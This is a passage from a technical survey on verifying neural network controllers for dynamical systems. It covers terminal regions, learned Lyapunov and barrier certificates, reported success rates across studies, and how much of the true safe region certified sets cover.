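where κ is a small positive number. The states in B with V(x) < ρ then form an invariant set, and all trajectories that start there converge to x\*. The requirement that F(x) lie in B is necessary because V may also be below ρ somewhere outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing. In the scalar example, V(x) = x² passes with ρ = 3.24 and κ = 0.1, which certifies the states between −1.8 and 1.8.

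The decrease is hard to verify very close to x\*, where V and its change both approach 0. In continuous time, Li and colleagues therefore check the decrease only between two levels, c₁ and c₂. Every trajectory that starts below c₂ then enters the smaller set below c₁ and stays there. This is enough for safety, which doesn't require convergence to a single point. In discrete time, a state could jump out of the unchecked centre, so one must also prove that one step from the centre stays below ρ. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) learns V as the sum of a quadratic term and a neural network, and analyses the area around the origin separately to overcome numerical problems there.

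These methods estimate the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the loop converges to the resting point. A terminal region must be safe and invariant. Part of a region of attraction, such as [1.5, 1.9] in the scalar example, is not necessarily both.

The terminal region S can also be a set that is invariant under a backup controller, provided a switch hands over control while the state is in S. Suppose the scalar plant has a backup that returns −clip(x, −2, 2), which makes [−4, 4] invariant. From 2.1, the original network drives the state to 3.71 after seven steps and 4.56 after eight, so the backup has to take over by the seventh step. As with a safety filter, the guarantee is lost if the switch fails. The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller with a verified backup in this way. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from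 Design-Time Identification* (2026) constructs such terminal regions while the system is running, for designs with several candidate controllers.

### Karg and Lucia's convergence proof

Karg and Lucia used the linear piece around the origin as the basis for a terminal region. For a linear plant x+ = Ax + Bu, write the network's output on this piece as u = Gx + g. They require two conditions:

1. g = 0, so the origin is a resting point of the loop.
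2. Every eigenvalue of A + BG has an absolute value below 1, so the linear loop is stable.

A trained network rarely meets condition 1 exactly. If the network in the scalar example returned −x + 0.05 near the origin, the loop would settle at 0.1 instead of 0. This offset does not necessarily make the loop unsafe, but it rules out a proof that the loop converges to the target.

Karg and Lucia remark that a network without biases always meets condition 1. However, every first-layer neuron of such a network switches along a line through the origin, so no single linear piece surrounds the origin. Omitting the biases therefore generally doesn't provide a useful terminal region.

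#### Repairing the last layer

Instead of retraining the network, Karg and Lucia adjust its last layer. The hidden layers alone determine where the linear pieces lie, so this adjustment doesn't move them. On the piece around the origin, the last hidden layer returns Hx + h, and the network's output is W(Hx + h) + b. To make it equal to −Kx, the linear-quadratic regulator, which is the optimal linear controller when no limits are active, the new weights have to satisfy

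WH = −K and Wh + b = 0.

Solving a convex optimization problem gives the solution that changes W and b the least. In their network with ten hidden neurons, two states and one input, W and b have eleven parameters in total and must satisfy three equations. A solution exists if K is a linear combination of the rows of H. This can fail when too few neurons are active near the origin, because each inactive neuron contributes a row of zeros to H.

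Karg and Lucia's repair needed only a tiny change, 0.00055 in the measure they minimized. With the matrices they print, both eigenvalues of the repaired loop have an absolute value of about 0.43. The new last layer also changes the output far from the origin, so any earlier proof about the network no longer applies. They therefore ran their one-step check on the repaired network.

#### Six steps in one program

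For the terminal region, they computed the largest invariant set of the linear loop within the piece, keeping only states where the linear controller respects all limits. The result is a small polygon described by seven inequalities. They then asked whether every trajectory from the much larger starting polygon lies in the small one after six steps.

This takes seven MILPs, one per inequality, each with six copies of the plant and network. Each copy has ten neurons plus two for clipping the output, so each program has 72 binary variables. All seven maxima were within the limits, so every trajectory from the starting polygon enters the terminal region by the sixth step and then converges to the origin.

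The starting polygon was already invariant, so the six-step proof adds a convergence guarantee but no new safety guarantee. The same programs could help prove safety from a starting set that is not invariant. But they constrain only the state after six steps, so a tool would also have to check that the states after one to five steps are safe.

### Meeting in the middle

A tool can also extend S backwards, so the forward analysis doesn't have to go all the way to S. In the scalar example, four forward steps from 1.9 lead to 1.49, and two backward steps enlarge S from [−1, 1] to [−1.56, 1.56], which contains 1.49.

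Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two directions for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. Their method, FaBRIC, takes F steps forward from the initial states and B steps backward from two targets:

- From the goal it computes inner sets, which contain only states that are certain to reach the goal. The forward set after F steps must lie inside the inner set.
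- From the unsafe states it computes outer sets, which contain every state that might become unsafe within B steps. The forward set after F steps must not touch any of them.

FaBRIC finds an outer set by solving MILPs for the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that can enter the target in one step. It then repeats the calculation inside the resulting box, where its approximation of the plant is tighter. The most successful variant for finding an inner set samples states in the outer set, keeps those that provably reach the target, and fits a large box into their convex hull. The sampling cannot lead to a false proof, because a forward analysis must then confirm that the loop maps the whole box into the target.

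The table compares FaBRIC with forward analysis alone on the largest of three controllers for each problem. Forward analysis proves both properties in one run, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | FaBRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with an actuator, 4 state variables | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 17 s | 9 s |
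| Unicycle, 4 state variables | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft attitude, 6 state variables | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

On the unicycle problem, FaBRIC proves both properties almost four times as fast as forward analysis. On the other two problems, it takes longer in total. Backward analysis needs the most computation for inner sets, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet automated the choice of F and B.

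These proofs cover only the first F + B steps, because nothing requires the loop to remain in the goal. If the goal is a safe invariant set, the proof extends to all time. The run from the unsafe states also becomes unnecessary if the forward sets and all the inner sets contain only safe states.

The same caution applies to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). It certifies initial states if every over-approximated set up to step K is safe and the last one lies in a goal set. These are the conditions of the combined theorem, except that the paper's definition does not require the goal set to be invariant.

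### Chains of learned certificates

A learned certificate can replace the forward analysis as well as the terminal region. In the spacecraft problem, Mandal and colleagues train a barrier certificate V that, wherever it is low, must also fall by at least ε per step until the spacecraft reaches the goal. Since V cannot fall forever, the spacecraft eventually reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The verifier checks only single steps, because docking takes 50 steps or more on average, too many for a program with a copy of the network for each step.

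A single certificate worked for starting positions up to 3 metres away in each direction, but attempts at 4 and 5 metres timed out. Mandal and colleagues therefore built a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The innermost controller steers the spacecraft to the docking area, and each further controller steers it into the region that the previous certificate covers. At run time, the system picks the innermost controller whose certificate covers the starting state and switches inwards whenever the spacecraft reaches the next region. The 11-metre proof from the previous section used five stages.

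The chain ends at a 0.7-metre-wide square around the target, and the certificates impose no condition on the spacecraft after it enters. That is reasonable if the mission ends with docking, but for a vehicle that has to hover at its destination, the innermost goal would have to be a terminal region.

### Training for K safe steps

Many verified controllers have no terminal region. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers to be provably safe for K steps. They chose a finite horizon because invariance had been extremely difficult to use for all but the simplest plants.

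Training starts with a one-step horizon and lengthens it in phases. In each phase, α,β-CROWN bounds the reachable sets, and the loss penalizes bounds that overlap unsafe states. The method also stores regions that came close to violating safety at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that training on later steps doesn't undo safety at earlier ones. If one controller cannot cover all initial states, the method trains additional controllers for the remaining states.

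| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of six other training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The horizons are much longer than those of the other methods, and 12 state variables are far too many for a grid. The tradeoff was a lower reward in lane following, 214 compared with 383 for the best alternative. On the other tasks, the reward was close to that of the alternatives or higher.

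The evidence for safety beyond K steps comes from simulation. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million initial states per task and found no violation within 500 steps. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the unsampled states are safe. In the scalar example, the states that stay safe for 80 steps and then fail are so close to 2 that random sampling would almost certainly miss them.

For lane following, a terminal region could close this gap. The car has a natural equilibrium, which is driving along the centre of the lane at the target speed. One would certify an invariant set around this equilibrium and check that it contains the reachable set after 80 steps. The training loss could penalize reachable-set bounds that extend outside the invariant set, just as it penalizes unsafe ones. Moving obstacles make this harder because the terminal region must exclude every position an obstacle will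 ever occupy.

Another option is to train the controller to make a chosen set invariant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for a double integrator with a non-convex safe region. Training took 625 iterations for a controller with only three hidden neurons. The paper notes that no controller can make certain sets invariant, and that it is unclear how to choose a suitable set for general plants. There is more freedom in choosing a terminal region, because it can be a small set near the resting point while the forward analysis covers the motion leading into it.

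## How often an invariant set is found

Most of the experiments described so far certify only one or a few controllers per plant, so they show that a method can work but not how often. Bacci and colleagues and Song and colleagues each ran one method on dozens of networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error to earn more reward. Both report high success rates, but the two rates measure different things, and neither is the probability that a tool can prove an arbitrary trained controller safe.

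### Thirty-nine controllers with a five-minute limit

Bacci and colleagues trained 39 networks with two hidden layers each, of 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other problems. Their tool had 300 seconds per controller to find a step at which the newest reachable set lay inside the earlier ones. The last two columns are averages over the successful runs:

| Problem | State variables | Proved safe | Step at which the sets closed | Time |
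|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 2 | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 2 | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues tested the same 22 cruise controllers at both levels of sensor error. A failed run is inconclusive, so the drop to 5 doesn't establish their conclusion that only a small fraction remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. Sensor error also makes the analysis harder, because the tool has to follow both actions near the states where the network switches between braking and accelerating, which produces more polyhedra.

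The sets closed after an average of 226 steps with sensor error, compared with 467 without it. This is probably because controllers that needed more steps ran out of time and so dropped out of the average.

With template polyhedra, shorter steps raised the number of successes on the cart-pole, but only from 3 to 4. Shorter steps made cell graphs less useful, but template polyhedra can follow small movements because the tool doesn't round them to fixed cells. The cart-pole proofs are also subject to the earlier reservation about the constant M.

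The cruise control results also conflict with the published starting values, which allow the following car to start 30 metres behind the lead car and 8 metres per second faster. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 8 seconds to remove the speed difference, and the gap shrinks by 32 metres in that time. No controller could avoid a crash from that start, so either the experiments used other values or the 20 proofs are wrong.

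### What the controllers and the tool had in their favour

These networks had already done well in simulation. One of the two cruise control rewards gave a point for every step without a crash. Bacci and colleagues attempted a proof for a network trained on this reward only once it averaged the maximum of 1,000 points, which meant driving for 100 seconds without a crash in every test run. They found a suitable threshold for the other reward by trial and error. Cart-pole training normally continued until the average score reached 7,950 out of 8,000.

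Testing controllers in simulation before verifying them makes sense, because there is no reason to attempt a proof for one that crashes in simulation. The success rate then describes only controllers that passed such a test. It would probably be lower among all trained networks, including those from failed or unfinished training.

The choice of template mattered even more. Boxes and octagons failed on cruise control and the cart-pole, so every success there used a template that Bacci and colleagues designed by hand for that plant. One template worked for most of a plant's controllers, so a new network usually doesn't need a new template. But success on a new plant also depends on finding a good template.

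The definition of safety also affects the count. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis on the same experiments, Bacci (2021) counts the bouncing ball as unsafe only when its height and speed are both zero. The training reward used a stricter condition, a speed of at least 1 metre per second. Proving that the ball always moves at least that fast could have been harder, and might be impossible, because a ball briefly stops at the top of each bounce.

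### Forty-five controllers and no forbidden states

Song and colleagues searched for invariant sets by training a change of coordinates while leaving the controller fixed. They compared their method with a baseline adapted from earlier work:

| Plant | State variables | Neurons in the controller | Sets found | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
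| Simple aircraft model | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The paper's method was faster than the baseline on all 40 pendulum and cart-pole loops. The baseline was faster on the aircraft, partly because it failed quickly. The experiments ran on a 32-core computer with one consumer graphics card. The verifier's time limit was long enough that no run reached it, so no attempt failed just for being slow, as could happen under the 300-second limit.

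The criterion for success was also weaker here than in the experiments of Bacci and colleagues. There were no initial or unsafe states to take into account, so any invariant set counted, however small. In the scalar example, [−0.01, 0.01] would have been enough. This matters most for the aircraft, where the sets had about a five-thousandth of the volume that the experts preferred.

The 20 pendulum results are also not 20 independent successes. Song and colleagues list the minimum, median, mean and maximum of the sets' widths and centres, and the pendulum figures are consistent only if 19 of the 20 sets have the same width and centre, to within rounding. Possibly every run started from the same change of coordinates, which already worked for 19 controllers with hardly any training. Each proof still holds for its own controller, but the pendulum was evidently an easy test, and repeating it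 20 times adds little evidence about how well the search works on difficult loops.

Five aircraft controllers are a small sample. A method that works on only 55 per cent of such controllers would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on all five. The cart-pole results are the strongest of the three, with 20 successes and invariant sets that clearly differ between controllers.

### A baseline made for another task

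The baseline's score of 0 out of 45 is not a fair measure of the original method, because Song and colleagues switched off its ability to change the controller when the search gets stuck. The method, from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it was not meant for fixed controllers.

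The baseline also has to prove more than invariance, because its Lyapunov function is valid only if the loop converges to a goal state chosen in advance. Yang and colleagues make the goal a resting point of the loop by subtracting the network's output at the goal and adding the input that holds the plant there. A network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this correction and usually settles slightly away from the goal.

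Karg and Lucia removed such an offset by repairing the last layer. The offset rules out a proof of convergence to the goal but not a proof of invariance. If the network in the scalar example returns 0.05 too much everywhere, [−1.8, 1.8] is still invariant, because the loop maps it to [−1.65, 1.75]. A check that leaves out a small box around the goal could still succeed, but only if the box is large enough to cover the offset.

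The comparison therefore shows that this particular method fails when the controller is frozen. It doesn't show how Song and colleagues' method would compare with another designed for fixed controllers, such as a search over parallelotopes.

### Controllers trained to pass the proof

Yang and colleagues do much better on the task their method was made for. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions from five random starting points per problem, using their own method and several earlier ones. The table gives the number of formally verified results, including those for a method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang:

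| Problem | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi, Hsieh and Zhang | Li and colleagues, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not tested | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

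The two-stage method works in continuous time and the other two in discrete time, so the comparison isn't exact. The first stage estimates the region from which the loop converges, sampling states both inside and outside the current estimate. The second stage searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and retrains on them.

Both stages were necessary. With only the first, every cart-pole controller passed the simulation test, but none passed formal verification. A controller can therefore work well in every simulated run even though its certificate is wrong somewhere. With only the second stage, none of the controllers passed even the simulation test.

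Li and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on larger problems too, but by a weaker standard. For three plants with six state variables, success means that a gradient search found no violation. For a quadrotor with 12, it means that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, although longer searches often found violations of the Lyapunov condition. Formal verification took about 4 seconds for the two-variable problems and 21 hours for the cart-pole. For one of the six-variable plants, proving only that a single level set is invariant took 58 hours.

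Other studies also find that joint training often fails. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) reports success rates between 12 and 100 per cent, depending on the method and the plant. It also criticizes checks that skip a region around the resting point, because they can pass a faulty certificate whose violations all lie inside that region. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), training from random weights often fails for high-dimensional plants, so its method starts from a standard linear controller that already stabilizes the plant locally.

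Training can also fail because the certificate's own network is too small. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the simplest of three architectures always succeeded on a linear system with four state variables. On a non-polynomial system, it failed even after 10,000 rounds of training, while a deeper network succeeded. The paper concludes that the required size depends more on the dynamics than on the number of state variables.

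Training can also aim at invariance directly, without a Lyapunov function. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss when the reachable set at step 22 fails to map into itself. After 16,400 rounds of training, a single pass of bound propagation confirmed an invariant set around the goal. This result is for one controller on one problem, so it doesn't give a success rate.

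When engineers can retrain, their chance of getting a certified controller is higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three attempts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one certified controller, and the failed attempts use up only computing time. A regulator who receives a finished controller can try other tools and templates, but must send the product back to get a different network.

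### Repairing a finished controller

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) respond to a failed proof by changing the controller's action in as few places as they can and trying again. Their controllers are logic circuits that choose one fixed action for each cell of a grid. They are easier to verify than the ReLU networks above because the tool never has to bound a neural network's output over a cell.

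All five cruise controllers were repaired and certified safe for unlimited time. The process was given only the definition of a crash and full braking as the alternative action. It took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13 per cent of the cells. Ordinary retraining was much less reliable. After 200,000 further training steps with a reward for safety, none of the comparison networks was completely safe, even in simulation.

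Three controllers for a spacecraft docking problem were certified as safe until docking, on the assumption that nothing goes wrong afterwards. One needed no repair. Another had been safe in every simulated run, but the proof succeeded only after a repair that changed five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of the runs from the initial region, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. No tool in a 2025 verification competition could certify a conventional neural controller for this spacecraft from all the required initial states, though the proof had to cover only 40 steps.

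A simulated car gave a result similar to the second docking controller's. It had no accidents in 1,000 runs, but the first proof attempt failed at the third step. The repair changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues note that the changed cells may have contained rare accidents that the simulations missed, or the bounds may have been too loose. The successful repair does not show which explanation is correct.

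## How much of the true safe region a certified set covers

A high success rate says little if the certified sets are tiny. The natural yardstick for their size is the true safe region, the largest invariant set inside the safe states. The coverage of a certified set is

coverage = volume of the certified set / volume of the true safe region.

In the scalar example, the true safe region is [−2, 2], so [−1.8, 1.8] covers 90 per cent of it. Changing units does not affect this percentage, because measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both volumes by 100.

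Coverage measures how much of the true safe region the proof certifies, not how good the controller is. The network from the section on imitation that pushes 1.4 times as hard has a true safe region of [−2.8, 2.8]. The same certified interval, [−1.8, 1.8], covers only 64 per cent of that region, even though this controller is better.

### Estimating the true safe region

The true safe region is usually unknown, so we have to bound its volume. An upper bound on this volume gives a lower bound on coverage, and a lower bound on the volume gives an upper bound on coverage.

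If a simulated trajectory reaches an unsafe state, its starting state lies outside the true safe region, barring rounding errors. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) begins with a large set and looks for starting states whose simulated trajectories leave the operating region.

If a simulated trajectory stays safe until it enters a certified invariant set, its starting state is safe forever. Otherwise, even a thousand safe steps do not prove that the next one will be safe.

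These two facts bound the true safe region from both sides. If a tool has certified [−1, 1] in the scalar example and simulates ten steps from random states in [−5, 5], only states between 1.983 and 2.052 from the origin remain undecided, about 1.4 per cent of the samples. Ten rounds of the inside-out and outside-in iterations gave the same limits. The set [−1.8, 1.8] therefore covers between 88 and 91 per cent of the true safe region, plus or minus the sampling error.

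Random sampling becomes inefficient when the region fills only a small part of the box around it. In the cart-pole experiment with the two-stage training method, Li and colleagues found a region that took up less than 1 per cent of the training box. If a region takes up a millionth of the box, only about ten out of ten million samples fall inside it.

The outside-in iteration provides certified outer bounds, which have no sampling error. The boxes that Ye and colleagues leave undetermined show how much volume is still in doubt. The largest control-invariant set is also an outer bound.

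With two or three state variables, one can map the true safe region accurately, though without proof, by simulating from every point of a dense grid. A grid with a thousand points per axis requires a million runs in two dimensions and a billion in three.

### Four ways to lose volume

A certified set can be too small for four different reasons, each of which the scalar example can show in isolation:

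| Source of loss | Example | Certified interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds | A lower line of slope 1/c for the network | [−√2, √2] | 71% |
| Rigid shape | Only symmetric intervals allowed, with states below −1 now unsafe | [−1, 1] out of [−1, 2] | 67% |
| Disturbance margin | Allowance for pushes of up to 0.25 that never occur | [−1.5, 1.5] | 75% |
| Stopping early | Three inside-out rounds from [−1, 1] | [−1.70, 1.70] | 85% |

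The disturbance margin reduces coverage only if the real disturbances are smaller than the assumed ones. If disturbances of 0.25 occur, the true safe region is only [−1.5, 1.5], and the certified set covers all of it.

A moderate loss of coverage in one dimension becomes severe in many dimensions. If a system consists of eight independent copies of the scalar loop and a tool certifies 71 per cent of the interval in each, it certifies only about a sixteenth of the total volume. Restricting the certified set to a fixed shape has a similar effect. The largest square inside a disc covers 64 per cent of it, but the largest cube inside an eight-dimensional ball covers 1.5 per cent.

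It helps to convert a volume ratio in n dimensions into a width ratio by taking the nth root. For the six-variable aircraft of Song and colleagues, 1/5,000 of the preferred volume corresponds to about a quarter of the preferred width in each direction.

### Why one box covered about 5 per cent

The largest invariant box that Fazlyab and colleagues found in 2019 extends 0.65 from the origin in each direction, so its area is 1.69. The state limits of ±5 enclose an area of 100, but no controller could keep the plant safe from most of those states. The plant is

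x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u,  x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

with inputs between −1 and 1.

The paper does not give the area of the largest control-invariant set, but it follows from these equations. For every whole number n,

x₁⁺ + n·x₂⁺ = 1.2(x₁ + (n + 1)x₂) + (1 + n/2)u.

Suppose the left-hand side has to stay between −bₙ and bₙ. The input can contribute at most 1 + n/2 in either direction, so x₁ + (n + 1)x₂ has to lie within ±bₙ₊₁, where

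bₙ₊₁ = (bₙ + 1 + n/2)/1.2 and b₀ = 5.

The states that satisfy these limits for every n form the largest control-invariant set, because from each of them a single input can satisfy all the limits at the next step. This set has an area of about 30.7, and the box covers 5.5 per cent of it. The box covers at least that share of the network's true safe region, since the network may not keep the plant safe from every state in the set.

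Most of the loss comes from the set's square shape. From the corner (c, c) of a square, the next value of x₁ is at least 2.4c − 1. This exceeds c when c is above 0.714, so no controller can keep the state in a square larger than that. The certified box has 83 per cent of the area of the largest square this limit allows, so loose bounds and an imperfect network can account for only a small part of the loss.

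A box with different proportions would cover somewhat more. The largest control-invariant box is |x₁| ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and it covers 13 per cent of the largest control-invariant set. To cover more, a tool needs a shape other than a box, however exact its bounds are. The invariant set that Li and You certified for a double integrator covers 74 per cent of the states from which their predictive controller has a plan.

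### Comparisons that keep the loop fixed

Most papers compare certified volumes with each other rather than with the true safe region. These comparisons are easiest to interpret when the loop stays the same and only the proof method changes.

*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) even keeps the shape fixed. For three plants without neural controllers, it certifies ellipsoids of the form V(x) ≤ c, where V is a quadratic Lyapunov function. A formula based on the worst curvature of the dynamics within a box gives a first value of c. A solver then checks directly how far c can rise before the proof fails. The volume of such an ellipsoid is proportional to c raised to the power n/2, which gives the ratios in the last column:

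| Plant | State variables | c from the formula | c from the solver | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with an obstacle | 2 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 6.3 |
| Two-machine power system with two obstacles | 2 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | 1.34 | 140.6 | 11,000 |

In four dimensions, the first ellipsoid was about a tenth as wide as the second in every direction, entirely because of loose bounds.

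Yang and colleagues kept the controller and the Lyapunov function fixed and changed only the conditions for a proof. An earlier method required the whole level set to lie inside the box that the verifier checks. Their test, like the one for terminal regions, can also certify the part of a level set inside the box when the rest extends past it. For a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, it certified visibly larger regions than the earlier method did for the same loops.

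### Comparisons that retrain the controller

The largest reported gains come from training the controller and its certificate together. The table compares the regions from Li and colleagues' two-stage method with the largest average region among the earlier methods they tested:

| Plant | State variables | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Volume ratio | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
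| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 380 | 2.7 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | 7.3 |

The last column makes the quadrotor result easier to judge. A region with 150,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction, which is still a large improvement.

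These ratios do not measure coverage, because each method trained its own controller. A larger region may mean that the proof misses fewer safe states, that more states are safe under the new controller, or both. The regions for the two six-variable plants also lack a formal proof.

### Tighter bounds and finer cells

The remedy depends on the source of the loss. If the bounds are loose, better slopes can recover volume without changing the set's shape, but they require more computation per box. In the scalar example, they recover all of the missing 29 per cent.

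Cutting the state space into smaller cells also tightens the bounds, but the number of cells needed rises steeply with dimension. Suppose the true safe region is an n-dimensional cube with K cells along each edge, and the method fails to certify only the outermost layer. The certified set then covers (1 − 2/K)ⁿ of the region. Covering 90 per cent takes 39 cells per edge in two dimensions, or about 1,500 in total, and 115 per edge in six dimensions, or 2.3 trillion in total. Subdividing only the cells near the boundary reduces these numbers.

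Sometimes the certified set is small only because the search stopped at the edge of the training region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* continues the search outwards without retraining. After certifying a box, the method checks the ring around it, then the next ring, and so on. Each step checks only the new ring, though the rings get larger.

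### Curved sets

A more flexible shape, such as one described by a polynomial, can follow the boundary of the true safe region more closely. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a representation. This turns the conditions for invariance into a convex problem once some of the unknowns are fixed.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) enlarges the certified set in stages, starting with a small ellipsoid derived from the linearized loop. One optimization program makes the set as large as possible without changing its shape, and the next changes the shape while ensuring that the new set contains the old one, so the certified region never shrinks. The earlier procedure had no systematic way to grow the region, and checking a larger area did not guarantee a larger result. According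 to Li and colleagues, methods of this kind typically scale poorly to larger problems.

Neural networks can describe more complicated shapes. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* trains a network to approximate a function W that is 0 at the resting point, rises towards 1 at the edge of the region from which the loop converges safely, and equals 1 outside it. For the exact W, every set W(x) ≤ c with c below 1 is invariant, and these sets fill the whole region as c approaches 1. The trained network only approximates W, so a verifier still has to find a level c whose set it can certify.

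In both two-variable examples, the resulting set was larger than the ellipse. α,β-CROWN took about five or six minutes per proof. For the four-variable system, the solver dReal did not finish within seven days, but α,β-CROWN succeeded.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, had used the same idea in continuous time. Their verified regions were close to the true ones, and their method could outperform sum-of-squares methods. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems with disturbances.

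A neural certificate can still be rigid if its architecture limits its shape. One design in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* guarantees that

μ²|x|²/2 ≤ V(x) ≤ ν²|x|²/2,

where |x| is the distance from the origin. This makes V positive everywhere else by construction, so the verifier has less to prove. But it also means that no point on the boundary of a level set can be more than ν/μ times as far from the origin as any other. Suppose the true safe region is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, and ν/μ is 3. No level set inside the ellipse can then cover more than about 37 per cent of it.

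### Unions of invariant sets

Taking the union of the invariant sets from several attempts takes almost no extra time. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* varies a number γ between attempts, which limits how quickly the state may approach the boundary. Trying three values of γ for a pendulum took 46 seconds in total, including the final check, and trying two values for a cart-pole took about 24 minutes. The plots show a larger region for the pendulum, but the paper gives no volumes.

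For these nonlinear plants, the final check shows only that some allowed input keeps the state in the union, so the guarantee requires a safety filter that corrects the controller when necessary. The check also relies on general nonlinear solvers, which may miss the worst state.

Taking the union of certified sets adds little coverage if the sets overlap heavily or have the same rigid shape. For the plant of Fazlyab and colleagues, combining the largest control-invariant box with the largest such square raises coverage only from 13 to 15 per cent.

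### Training for a large region

When engineers can still change the controller, they can make a large certified region part of the training objective. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues starts with a small training box. It regularly simulates trajectories from the current estimate of the region and expands the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. A fixed box would limit the region and might also cut off trajectories that swing outwards before they converge.

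*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) also expands the region during training. On a pendulum, this took longer than training without expansion but gave a significantly larger region. Some simulated trajectories that started outside the final region also converged, so the certified region did not include every starting state that converges.

A larger region takes more work to verify. Training the controller on the verifier's bounds can reduce that work. Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

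### When a small set is enough

A safety proof does not require high coverage. In the scalar example with initial states [1.5, 1.9], the interval [0, 1.9] is enough, although it covers only 47.5 per cent of the true safe region. The interval [−1.8, 1.8] covers 90 per cent but leaves out the initial states above 1.8. A terminal region can be even smaller than [0, 1.9].

High coverage matters more when the starting state is not known in advance, or when a monitor switches to a backup controller at the edge of the certified set. In the scalar example, a monitor that uses [−1, 1] would interrupt the network at 1.5, even though the network would have brought the state back to 0.
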